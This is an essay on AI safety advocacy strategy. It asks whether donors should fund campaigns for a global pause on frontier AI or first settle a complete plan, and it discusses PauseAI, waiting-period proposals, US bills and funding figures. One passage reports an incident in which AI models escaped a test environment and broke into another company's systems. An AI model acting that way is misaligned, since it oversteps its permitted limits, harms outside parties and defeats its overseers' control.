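# Marginal and all-or-nothing advocacy in AI safety: when to put more effort behind a single policy demand

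## The choice between one more unit of effort and a complete plan

AI safety advocacy tries to persuade governments, companies and the public to reduce the risks of advanced AI, including the risk that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Advocates disagree about how complete a plan they need before making a large demand. The largest demand most of them make is a global pause, a worldwide halt to the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). Some would press for a pause now and work out the details as support grows. Others think the demand is worth little until someone has settled how a pause would work, or that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

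A donor with $100,000 could give it to a group that campaigns for a global pause, where it might pay one organiser for a year. She could hire lawyers and arms-control specialists to draft the treaty a pause would need, with rules on which chips count, who inspects the data centres and when the pause ends. Or she could fund alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Other people already fund all three, so she has to decide where another $100,000 would change the most.

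### Effort, thresholds and plans

An *ask* is the policy that an advocate demands, such as a global pause or mandatory audits of AI companies. The donor's money is a *marginal unit of effort*, meaning the next dollar or hour, judged by the difference it makes given what other people are already spending. Its value can be far from the average value of the campaign's spending. A campaign that won over forty legislators with its first million dollars has a high average, but the next $100,000 may buy only a second round of meetings with the same forty people.

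Effort has *diminishing returns* when each added unit achieves less than the one before, and *increasing returns* when each achieves more. Diminishing returns are the usual guess, since campaigners tend to take the easiest opportunities first. Increasing returns are plausible in politics because many policies have a *threshold*, the amount of political pressure at which a government adopts them. A measure needs a fixed, published number of signatures to get on a state ballot. A bill in Congress also needs a known number of votes, but nobody can say in advance how many meetings, advertisements or phone calls will win those votes.

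*Neglectedness* is how little effort a policy demand receives relative to its importance. Under diminishing returns, the next dollar achieves the most when spent on a neglected demand. Under increasing returns, neglect may be a bad sign, because the demand could be so far below its threshold that another $100,000 would have no noticeable effect.

A *complete strategy* is a plan that covers the ask, its enforcement, its end conditions and what happens if it fails. For a global pause, the plan would say who tracks the chips, what finding would allow training to resume, and what participating countries do if another country cheats or never signs. An ask can also affect other asks. On a common view, making a demand uses up some of the advocates' *political capital*, their limited supply of goodwill and attention. The presence of more radical groups can also raise or lower support for moderate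 ones, which is called the *radical flank effect*.

"All-or-nothing" has two meanings in this dispute that are easily confused. An *all-or-nothing outcome* either happens in full or does not happen, as when a bill fails whether it is one vote short or forty. *All-or-nothing effort* is the view that advocates should give a policy demand either a full campaign within a complete strategy or no effort. Partial effort can still have value when the outcome is all-or-nothing, because an advocate who does not know where the threshold for success lies has some chance of crossing it with any given unit of effort. Someone who favours all-or-nothing effort therefore needs a further premise, for instance that the threshold is known to be far away or that an unprepared campaign does damage.

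### Kinds of pause

The word "pause" is ambiguous until one adds who stops and on what terms.

- A *global* pause aims to cover every country and company at the frontier. In the version that Scott Alexander described in 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, participating governments would ban models trained with more computing power than, say, GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading model. They would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out.
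- A *unilateral* pause is one company or country stopping while others continue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to work on safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
- A *conditional* pause starts, continues or ends only when some stated condition holds. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its own risk policy, until the company can build better controls, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.

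Conditional pauses are the easiest of these to agree on in the abstract. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that AI companies should pause if they detect such capabilities. Agreement is harder in a specific case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Nolan reported about a week after the disclosure that OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident met its "critical" threshold, though several outside experts thought that it might have. A conditional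 pause depends on a clear test for when to stop, and in this case the company that would have to stop was also judging whether the test had been met.

Alexander summarised a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, and sorted their positions into five. A "simple pause" would ask companies to stop for six months or so. A "surgical pause" would begin just before dangerous AI arrives and last about as long as the lead over less careful rivals allows. A "regulatory pause" would last until a regulator for frontier models was ready. Those who expected AI to fool any regulator favoured a "total stop", and those who expected a halt to backfire favoured "no pause". The organisers could find nobody to argue for the simple pause, even though many participants had signed a letter asking for one. Astral Codex Ten explains that companies might need six months to prepare for their next big training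 run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the halt, so capabilities would jump when it ended. The companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground as a result.

The options have moved since then. A week after the July 2026 employee letter described below, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four measures that the US government could impose on domestic companies, roughly in order of difficulty:

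1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety work whose code and outputs the company publishes.
3. A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only some months after its training ends, perhaps nine. (They would pick either this or the minimum shares.)
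4. A ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors to judge it.

The temporary pause is now only a stopgap until finer controls are ready. Much of the attention has shifted from the size of training runs to AI systems that do AI research. When each generation of these systems helps build a more capable successor, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

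The same group had recently published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a much fuller proposal for an international agreement. They produced the four domestic measures in "the better part of a week" and published them to start a discussion, though they said none was as polished as Plan A. They think the government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, but that preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. If they are right, a pause would benefit from a complete strategy but doesn't require one, at least within one country.

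### The political setting

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no major laboratory stopped. That spring Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, which turned the appeal into an ongoing campaign for a global pause, with street protests. A further statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. This statement specified conditions for ending the prohibition, whereas the 2023 letter had specified only a minimum of six months, but it still had no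 means of enforcement.

The next large appeal came from employees of frontier AI companies, 1,171 of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". In the terms above, the employees asked for the missing parts of a complete strategy, especially verification, and left the demand for a slowdown for later. Mowshowitz defended this order in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that coordination will come too late if nobody lays the groundwork first.

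Other people responded to the same alarm in different ways. In September the people who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws wrote, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing capable of preventing a catastrophe. Later that month a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, in a letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). The coalition asked for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for any kind of pause. The Future of Life Institute signed the letter. An organisation can support more than one demand, but its staff still have to decide which one to spend their next hour on.

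Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed proposal from within the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and because he expects great benefits from it and believes companies can build it safely. His speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own and may lengthen it.

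Unlike a vote, a waiting period can vary in length, and one can estimate how much delay each length would produce. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The figures depend on one forecasting model of a process nobody has yet observed in full, but the reason for the short delays is simple enough that it probably holds in other forecasting models too. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near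 the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress as of December 4, 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No bill orders a pause, but SAFE would let officials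 impose something close to one. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. A new Congress begins on January 3, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. A rival draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Some advocates worry more that a weak bill will pass than that no bill will. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating could forestall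 stronger regulation if it passed.

Bolder demands have meanwhile entered ordinary politics. During the autumn election campaign, in which safety groups had become a major source of money, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). One of the bills, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would restrict how developers use computing resources (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, 2026). The moratorium would be a pause by one state on one kind of development, but legislators can vote on it.

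In 2023, a donor could back the call for a global pause or fund research, and had few other developed proposals to choose from. A donor today can also consider three federal bills, a state moratorium and a waiting period, and advocates disagree about how she should spend her $100,000. Some would put it behind the call for a global pause now, because they think the call is neglected and that a stronger movement can settle the details as it grows. Others would finish a complete strategy before campaigning, because they expect a demand without enforcement or end conditions to fail or do harm. Others would spend the money on a different demand or on alignment research, because they expect it to achieve more there.

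## The case for putting more effort behind the call for a pause

A donor who gives her $100,000 to a pause campaign now will probably be paying for a campaign that fails, and many people who favour the donation accept this. Michael Dickens, who publishes his reasoning each year before he donates, wrote in November 2025 that he did not think the pause plan would work. In the same post he planned to give $40,000 to a group campaigning for it, because he thought even less of the other plans. The case for giving as he did rests on four claims:

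1. An advocate need only shift the odds of a pause, and does not have to win it alone.
2. The call for a pause gets little money and few staff relative to its importance.
3. A movement can press a simple demand before anyone has settled the details.
4. The movement has to exist before a political opening comes, because nobody can build one in the short time that an opening lasts.

Dickens argues as a donor. Da Rui and Fournes give the organisers' side in PauseAI's summer 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes is now PauseAI's chief executive. PauseAI, which Meindertsma founded, is a federation of national groups, most of them in Europe. It is separate from PauseAI US, which was Dickens's main choice in both 2024 and 2025.

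### Shifting the odds

Until 2024, Dickens had never donated to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He cared more about animals, and had supported global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most, partly to put off deciding. When he reconsidered, he estimated a 75% chance that, if the two had equal funding, the next dollar would do more good reducing existential risk than supporting animal-focused work on the long-term future. At the funding levels of the time, his estimate was 65%. He then compared ways of reducing the risk from AI and said how confident he was in most of his answers.

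| Question | Dickens's answer in 2024 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI policy more promising than alignment research? | Yes | 80% |
| Should developers slow down, or build more capable models while they do safety research? | Slow down | 85% |
| Should the next unit of effort go to working with AI companies or against them? | Against them | 80% |
| Is policy advocacy more neglected than policy research? | Yes | 90% |
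| Does going from no regulation to mediocre regulation matter more than going from mediocre to good? | Yes | 70% |
| Is it fairly easy to write a law that slows AI? | Yes | 50% |

He had less to say about whom advocates should talk to. He thought that advocacy to both politicians and voters needed money, because each politician matters more than each voter, but voters are more receptive and politicians tend to follow them. He also admitted that his preference for advocacy over policy research was mostly a feeling. The percentages are one careful person's judgements, and some have little support.

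Dickens's main argument for policy over alignment research compares a donation to a vote. A vote changes the result only if it breaks a tie, so it is worth the most in a close election. Likewise, a donation to alignment research is worth the most if total spending ends up close to the cost of a solution. Dickens's median guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Both guesses are so uncertain that their ranges overlap, so a donation could matter even though it looks worthless at the medians. As an illustration, if each guess could easily be ten times too high or too low (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) and the errors were independent, spending would exceed the cost about 8% of the time.

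With his own inputs, Dickens estimated that a dollar spent on policy did about three times as much good as a dollar spent on research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, and it fell below one if alignment had close to an even chance of being solved without government intervention. Dickens called the numbers made up. He had chosen policy before he built the model, and said he would have changed the model if research had come out ahead. The model is still useful for showing that the choice depends chiefly on the chance that alignment succeeds without regulation, but it adds no independent support for policy.

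The voting analogy can also count against funding a pause campaign. If governments would need a hundred times the present pressure to agree to a pause, a donation to the campaign would be like a vote in a landslide, very unlikely to change the outcome. The threshold is uncertain, so the donation might still matter, as a donation to alignment research might, but Dickens did not estimate how much pressure a pause would require.

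Pause campaigners also answer that their work has value even if no pause follows. Da Rui and Fournes say they are building an organised body of voters who care about catastrophic risk and would help any serious safety policy. PauseAI US has already campaigned on policies other than a pause. In May 2025 it organised letters asking Congress to reject a ten-year block on AI regulation, and it later ran a campaign for the AI Risk Evaluation Act. But a donor would then be paying partly for work on ordinary regulation, so PauseAI US would have to be compared with groups that do that work full-time.

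Similar caution applies to arguments based on the public's combined influence. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that the public could have an enormous effect in aggregate, probably larger than that of the AI companies, though each person's effect is modest. He writes that polls already show most Americans, Europeans and Australians are worried about the pace of AI development, but that the issue is not yet one of their top concerns. If he is right, a campaign mainly needs to get people to give more weight to an opinion they already hold. That seems easier than changing their opinions, but this doesn't show how many people one more organiser would influence.

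Dickens kept the same priorities in 2025 but changed several of the views behind them. He had become more worried about dangers that would remain even if AI systems did what their developers intended, such as misuse, harm to animals and the gradual loss of human influence. He believed, weakly, that a pause was the best way to handle those too. In 2024 he had only guessed that protests work, but after reviewing the strongest studies in April 2025 he was fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help. However, the good evidence was about nationwide protests, and he could find none on protests as small as those against AI. He found the evidence on disruptive protests ambiguous.

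He had also grown more wary of AI safety organisations, and thought a large minority of them were predictably making things worse. He now gave more weight to how openly a group talks about extinction. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% and saw no feasible plan for avoiding it. He called pause advocacy the least bad option, but admitted that he had no strong argument for ranking it first.

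### How neglected the call for a pause is

PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year, across more than 15 countries. Da Rui and Fournes take this as a sign of how neglected their work is. Some other AI safety organizations have far more money. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Kairos, which recruits and trains people for the field, has raised $50 million (Covarrubias, 2026, *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*). Either sum would fund PauseAI at its past rate for well over a century.

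Staff counts show a similar pattern, though they are noisier. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a US lobbying group, used websites and LinkedIn to count staff at organisations that work on AI governance. He classed people by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He arrived at 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the US, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1.

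Green-Lowe argued that this is backwards because researchers help mainly by making advocates more effective, so their value depends on how many advocates there are. A building crew of 1,000 can use a full-time surveyor, but a crew of two would do better with another carpenter.

His count has weaknesses. He made quick judgements about who belonged on the list, and he did not publish it, to protect people's privacy. He left out technical alignment researchers, full-time students and most staff based in Britain. He also had a stake in the answer, because most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund his organisation and its ten staff were likely to need other jobs soon. He excluded those staff from the count, but including them all as advocates would still have left a ratio of 3.1 researchers to each advocate. He also tried assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their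 time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional, and the ratio was still a little under 3 to 1.

Drawing a conclusion from this about the next hire is harder. Advocates can reuse research, unlike a carpenter's labor, so one good draft treaty would serve every group that wants one. Green-Lowe complained mostly about abstract work that never comments on any particular law, which leaves open whether more work on the design of a pause would be worthwhile.

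Green-Lowe's 56 American advocates also promote many different policies. PauseAI US has three employees, about 5% of that total if they are all advocates. In a wider count in 2025, Stephen McAleese found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical work and 500 on everything else. Green-Lowe's advocates would be about 5% of McAleese's total, and those whose main demand is a pause would be a small part of that 5%. The two counts cover different places and kinds of work, so the comparison gives only an order of magnitude.

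Funding totals are even less reliable. In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, published a map of $2.9 billion in funding, but it mixes money already given with money that funders are only projected to give, so it cannot be used as a yearly budget for the field.

A rough estimate of the share that goes to pause advocacy therefore has to start from the groups' budgets. ControlAI, which lobbies politicians in Britain and the US and supports a pause, has a budget about ten times PauseAI's, by PauseAI's account. That suggests the two groups and PauseAI US together spend $3 million to $5 million a year. If philanthropists spend between $100 million and $500 million a year on AI safety, which is a guess, pause advocacy gets between 0.6% and 5% of it. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024. Including all of that would raise the range to between 4%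 and 22%, but the institute does much besides calling for a pause. "A few per cent" is probably right for groups whose main demand is a pause, but the estimate depends more on which groups are included than on any other uncertainty.

Gates (2026) makes a broader claim of neglect in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, concluding from summaries collected from grassroots groups that their advocacy is arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates warns that most of the groups wrote their own summaries and that nobody has checked them independently. Gates also founded one such group, Humans in Control, and so has inside knowledge and an obvious sympathy for this work. The groups' goals differ, and money for grassroots work may therefore do little for the specific call for a pause. Humans in Control, for example, campaigns for AI safeguards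 in general, with an international agreement not to build uncontrollable AI as its long-term aim.

Neglect is a weak argument for funding pause campaigns if funders looked at them and had good reasons to decline. One reader of PauseAI's appeal, who supports funding the group, suggested that its real problem was low standing. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. PauseAI's leaders answered that the institute has much greater reach, and that some prominent scientists avoid advocacy to protect a reputation for neutrality. Both explanations could be true, but donors have reason to care which matters more, because money can buy reach more easily than standing.

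The lack of funding may be weak evidence of low quality. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd reports that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures had stopped funding several categories of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. A funding gap can therefore reflect one funder's policy rather than the separate judgments of many. Dickens avoided groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thought it favoured respectable organisations that play down the risk of extinction. Another large funder, Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is more sympathetic and lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* of 2026.

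The gap may also close soon. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic had gone public by late November, according to Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Most of the money will go to other causes, but one ten-thousandth of it would be $4 million, about what the pause groups spend now. Safety and populist campaign committees already spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterms, according to Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*, though that money went to supporting candidates and not to a pause movement.

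People who got rich from AI companies may not want to fund a campaign to stop those companies. One reader of PauseAI's appeal was looking for causes that Anthropic money would not soon flood, and thought PauseAI US might be a good fit because its director opposes working for Anthropic at all. The new money could also disappear. Chen asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that even safety funders outside those companies have much of their wealth tied to AI. One person Chen consulted relayed Claude's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. The call for a pause therefore looks neglected today, but donors should be less sure that it will stay neglected.

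### Making a simple demand before the details

PauseAI's leaders describe a pause as a way to prevent catastrophe, and say they would support a better way if one appeared. They chose it partly because they think a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policy options. They publicly demand a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. They reject a unilateral pause as a long-term answer.

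Da Rui and Fournes leave most of the treaty's details to others. They borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who argued that lasting movements need four roles. Citizens show that a concern is normal, rebels force it into public view, reformers work inside institutions, and change agents organise ordinary people into a lasting force. PauseAI sees itself as a change agent. It expects policy organisations such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to write proposals and brief politicians, while it organises the voters who give politicians a reason to consider those proposals. Da Rui and Fournes describe Moyer's scheme as a rule of thumb.

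Dickens reached a similar conclusion by considering the risk of delay. Careful regulation takes time to write, and he thought there was a real chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years. He did not think better rules would be worth waiting for if the wait raised the risk of extinction by even one percentage point. He also doubted that the extra care would improve the rules much, because an ideal law would permit safe AI and forbid dangerous AI, and nobody knows how to tell them apart well enough to write such a law. Finally, some of the drafting was already done, since anyone could start from SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

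That last argument works better for domestic regulation than for a global pause. SB 1047 does not help with inspecting Chinese data centres or deciding when a worldwide halt should end. Dickens wrote in 2025 that he had no idea how to bring about global regulation, but hoped that national rules in the US, China and the EU would make a treaty easier to reach.

Some organisers would simplify the message further. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a group called Firebell whose members would endorse a single statement, not yet written, that AI poses a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency. They would not have to agree on a policy. Their job would be to "make noise" by talking to relatives, writing to politicians or ringing bells outside AI companies. Grace expects a simple statement to limit how far the group's message can drift and to make drift easier to police.

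Opponents can exploit a demand that lacks details. A reader of PauseAI's appeal relayed a similar worry from a private group chat: a mass movement creates pressure to do something about AI, but better-organised interests decide what gets done. The leading companies might end up with a government-approved consortium that protects them from competitors and keeps building the same systems. Or a one-sided halt might leave China as the only country developing frontier AI. The chat's historical example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, a US regulator that, on this telling, was captured by the railways it regulated.

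Other readers replied that this objection applies to any attempt at regulation, since even one that lobbyists negotiate in private can be captured. They added that a captured regulator is worse than none only if it increases the danger. One of them doubted that a consortium would, since there would at least be less of a race. The reader who had raised the objection agreed that it was a poor reason to abandon the campaign, but still thought a public movement might be easier to capture than quiet diplomacy.

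PauseAI's leaders took the objection more seriously than some of their defenders did, and accepted that good intentions do not make action better than inaction. They argued that a precise demand protects a movement because supporters can see when someone has replaced it with something else. The leaders say they are relying on this sort of vigilance, and there was a small example of it at a meeting of national groups. One volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines, and within minutes another, who had experience in climate campaigning, pointed out how companies could use them for greenwashing. PauseAI also requires its national groups to sign a charter and can withdraw their right to use its name.

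Keeping the message on catastrophe is proving difficult. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. In February 2026, PauseAI and groups that focus on present-day harms held a march in London with about 300 participants. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who came because of those harms converged on a pause of their own accord at the assembly afterwards. A reader who was there disputed this, saying that the organising groups had agreed on the demand in advance, that people at the tables had only listed their concerns, and that nobody seemed to have changed their mind. The same reader said that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned existential risk.

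A short demand protects the message only if the organisation keeps stating the reason for it. PauseAI's division of labour also depends on someone else being funded to do the rest. Its leaders list a technical framework that is "ready to execute" among the conditions for a pause, so they consider the details necessary but think other people can finish them while the movement grows.

### Building the movement before an opening comes

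PauseAI argues that politicians do nothing about AI risk because acting would use up political capital and no voters have asked for it. In its example, a member of the European Parliament listens to an expert's briefing, more or less believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, and still takes no action. Something like this happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. A politician's staff also told a volunteer in Australia that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

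Da Rui and Fournes think a global pause needs visible public support, agreement among experts and other elites, and political will in several major powers. They think it also needs a finished technical plan and the ability to turn a shock, such as an accident or a dramatic new capability, into political action. Movements sometimes grow many times over in the days after a shock, which the writers Mark and Paul Engler call a "moment of the whirlwind". Only an organisation that already has trained local leaders, contacts with politicians and a way to reach its supporters can put the new people to work. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system for this purpose and has used it once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos.

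This is an argument for acting early even if a pause looks impossible now. It also explains why PauseAI puts so much effort into training. Organisers train other organisers, who start groups of their own, so growth compounds as long as there are people to recruit. About 200 people apply to volunteer each month, and the leaders say that newcomers arrive faster than the federation can absorb them. If so, extra money would do more good spent on organisers than on advertising, which would bring in still more applicants.

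Governments can act without public pressure. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model temporarily, and a reader of the appeal pointed out that no visible public movement had asked for it. The same reader suspected that anyone in the field with White House contacts had far more leverage than a protest group. PauseAI's leaders conceded that policymakers sometimes act unprompted, but argued that a durable international pause needs public pressure in a way that a one-off ban does not, because it would go against both a powerful industry and the government's wish to stay ahead. They added that a new administration can undo an overnight decision just as quickly as it was made.

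The reply is reasonable about durability, but it weakens the claim that a movement must be ready before an opening comes, since a few officials may use the opening before any movement can respond. A movement might matter more afterwards, by defending a restriction that officials had already imposed. PauseAI's leaders also mention this role, and the Fable ban suggests it may be the more realistic one.

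Their funding request shows what the capacity would cost:

- About $300,000 a year would keep the executive team employed and pay for two training conferences, without growth.
- About $1 million would add two regional organisers and directors for operations, policy and fundraising. It would also provide seed money for new national groups, with a focus on Asia.
- About $3.5 million would pay for five regional organisers, public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, a content team and the group's first paid campaigns. Support for national groups would grow roughly tenfold.

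At the time of the appeal, PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026. The donor's $100,000 would cover a third of the lowest budget. Her gift would keep the organisation open for a year if others had already promised $200,000, but only for about four months if nobody else gave. Her marginal effect therefore depends heavily on what other donors give, as well as on whether the campaign works.

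Fournes is at least 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement within two years. PauseAI's record so far is mostly of activity: thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries, briefings for more than 40 members of the German parliament, and a statement signed by 152 German professors. These are impressive results for the budget. The closest thing to an effect on policy is a suggestion from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament. He suggested that the EU's code of practice for AI models might one day restrict development beyond certain capability thresholds. PauseAI's leaders say it is too early to trace what their new structure has achieved.

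Gates mainly argues for speed, because the window for slowing AI down is probably short. Extra money would therefore be useful within weeks, not months, and groups short of funds become too cautious to take the opportunities they have. Humans in Control, the group Gates founded, aims to make AI safeguards a serious issue in the 2028 election, which may be too late if the window is as short as Gates thinks.

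PauseAI's location is a bigger problem than its speed. Companies in the US and, to a lesser extent, China build the most capable AI, and PauseAI has no organisation in either country. One reader who otherwise liked its strategy gave this as the main reason for not donating. The reader guessed, admittedly without data, that a treaty is about three times as likely to succeed if it starts with American policymakers as with Australian ones. Australian volunteers replied that their country has good relations with the US and trades heavily with China, and that a proposal from a group of less powerful countries would not look like either side giving in to the other. They added that hardly anyone else is talking to Australian politicians about AI risk. If a dollar buys more than three times as much influence there as in Washington, that would make up for the lower chance of success.

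American readers were more troubled by what the appeal said about PauseAI US. It said only that PauseAI and PauseAI US have different leaders and approaches. One commenter argued that nobody could evaluate PauseAI without knowing how the two groups had developed together, and asked for more candour from an organisation that was raising money. Another thought the distinction would matter little to the public, since groups with almost the same name will share a reputation whatever their legal status.

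The dispute was partly about conduct. The first commenter accused the director of PauseAI US of unfair personal attacks on people who deal with AI companies. An employee defended telling people that it is wrong to work for those companies, and said the group's priority was to get volunteers into meetings with congressional offices. PauseAI's staff said Fournes would answer questions about the history when he returned from leave. A donor who wants to fund outreach to Congress would have to give to PauseAI US, whose work PauseAI's appeal does not describe. What either group does could also hurt the other.

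## The case for settling a complete strategy first

PauseAI expects other organisations to work out how a pause would operate while it builds support for one. Some people who are just as worried about AI think this gets the order wrong. In their view, public pressure and a working plan are each worth more when the other exists. If the US government committed to a global pause without China's agreement or any way to inspect data centres, the campaign for a pause might have achieved very little.

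Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he wants the world to build an "off-switch" (transcript on openparliament.ca). He means the technical, institutional and legal capability to halt frontier development if governments decide to. "We're not there yet," he said, adding that the political will is also missing.

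The weak form of the claim is that more pressure achieves little until the other parts of the strategy exist. A donor who believes only this should fund whichever part is scarcest, which might still be pressure. The strong form is that pressure without a plan does harm, because governments may respond with a pause that stops the wrong developers or that nobody knows how to end. A donor who believes this should not fund the campaign.

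### Pauses that stop only some developers

In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10% and thought that even decades of preparation might not be enough. If it had been up to him, the whole world would have paused immediately, with regulation to back the pause. He was less sure that a "partial pause" would be good, such as one that a government imposes by executive order and enforces weakly.

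Such an order could do harm. Companies that take the law seriously would stop training, while others would move it abroad or relabel it. Everyone could keep buying chips. The next president could cancel the order with a signature, and training would resume on better hardware, with the less careful companies closer to the lead.

Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, went further in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that alignment researchers learn mostly by trying ideas on current models, so a pause would push them back to theory or outdated systems. She thought any realistic pause would leave out some countries and would not cover hardware, so development would move to less careful places, and she too expected capabilities to jump when the pause ended. She was also much more optimistic than Karnofsky about alignment, so she saw less to gain from extra time.

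Parts of Belrose's argument are now out of date. Vitalik Buterin (2026) notes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that AI has since gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, so researchers would have far more capable systems to study during a halt today. The main proposals for a global pause now cover chips, and some also cover research, but governments may not adopt them. California's proposed moratorium on self-improving AI looks much more like the pause Belrose criticised than like a treaty.

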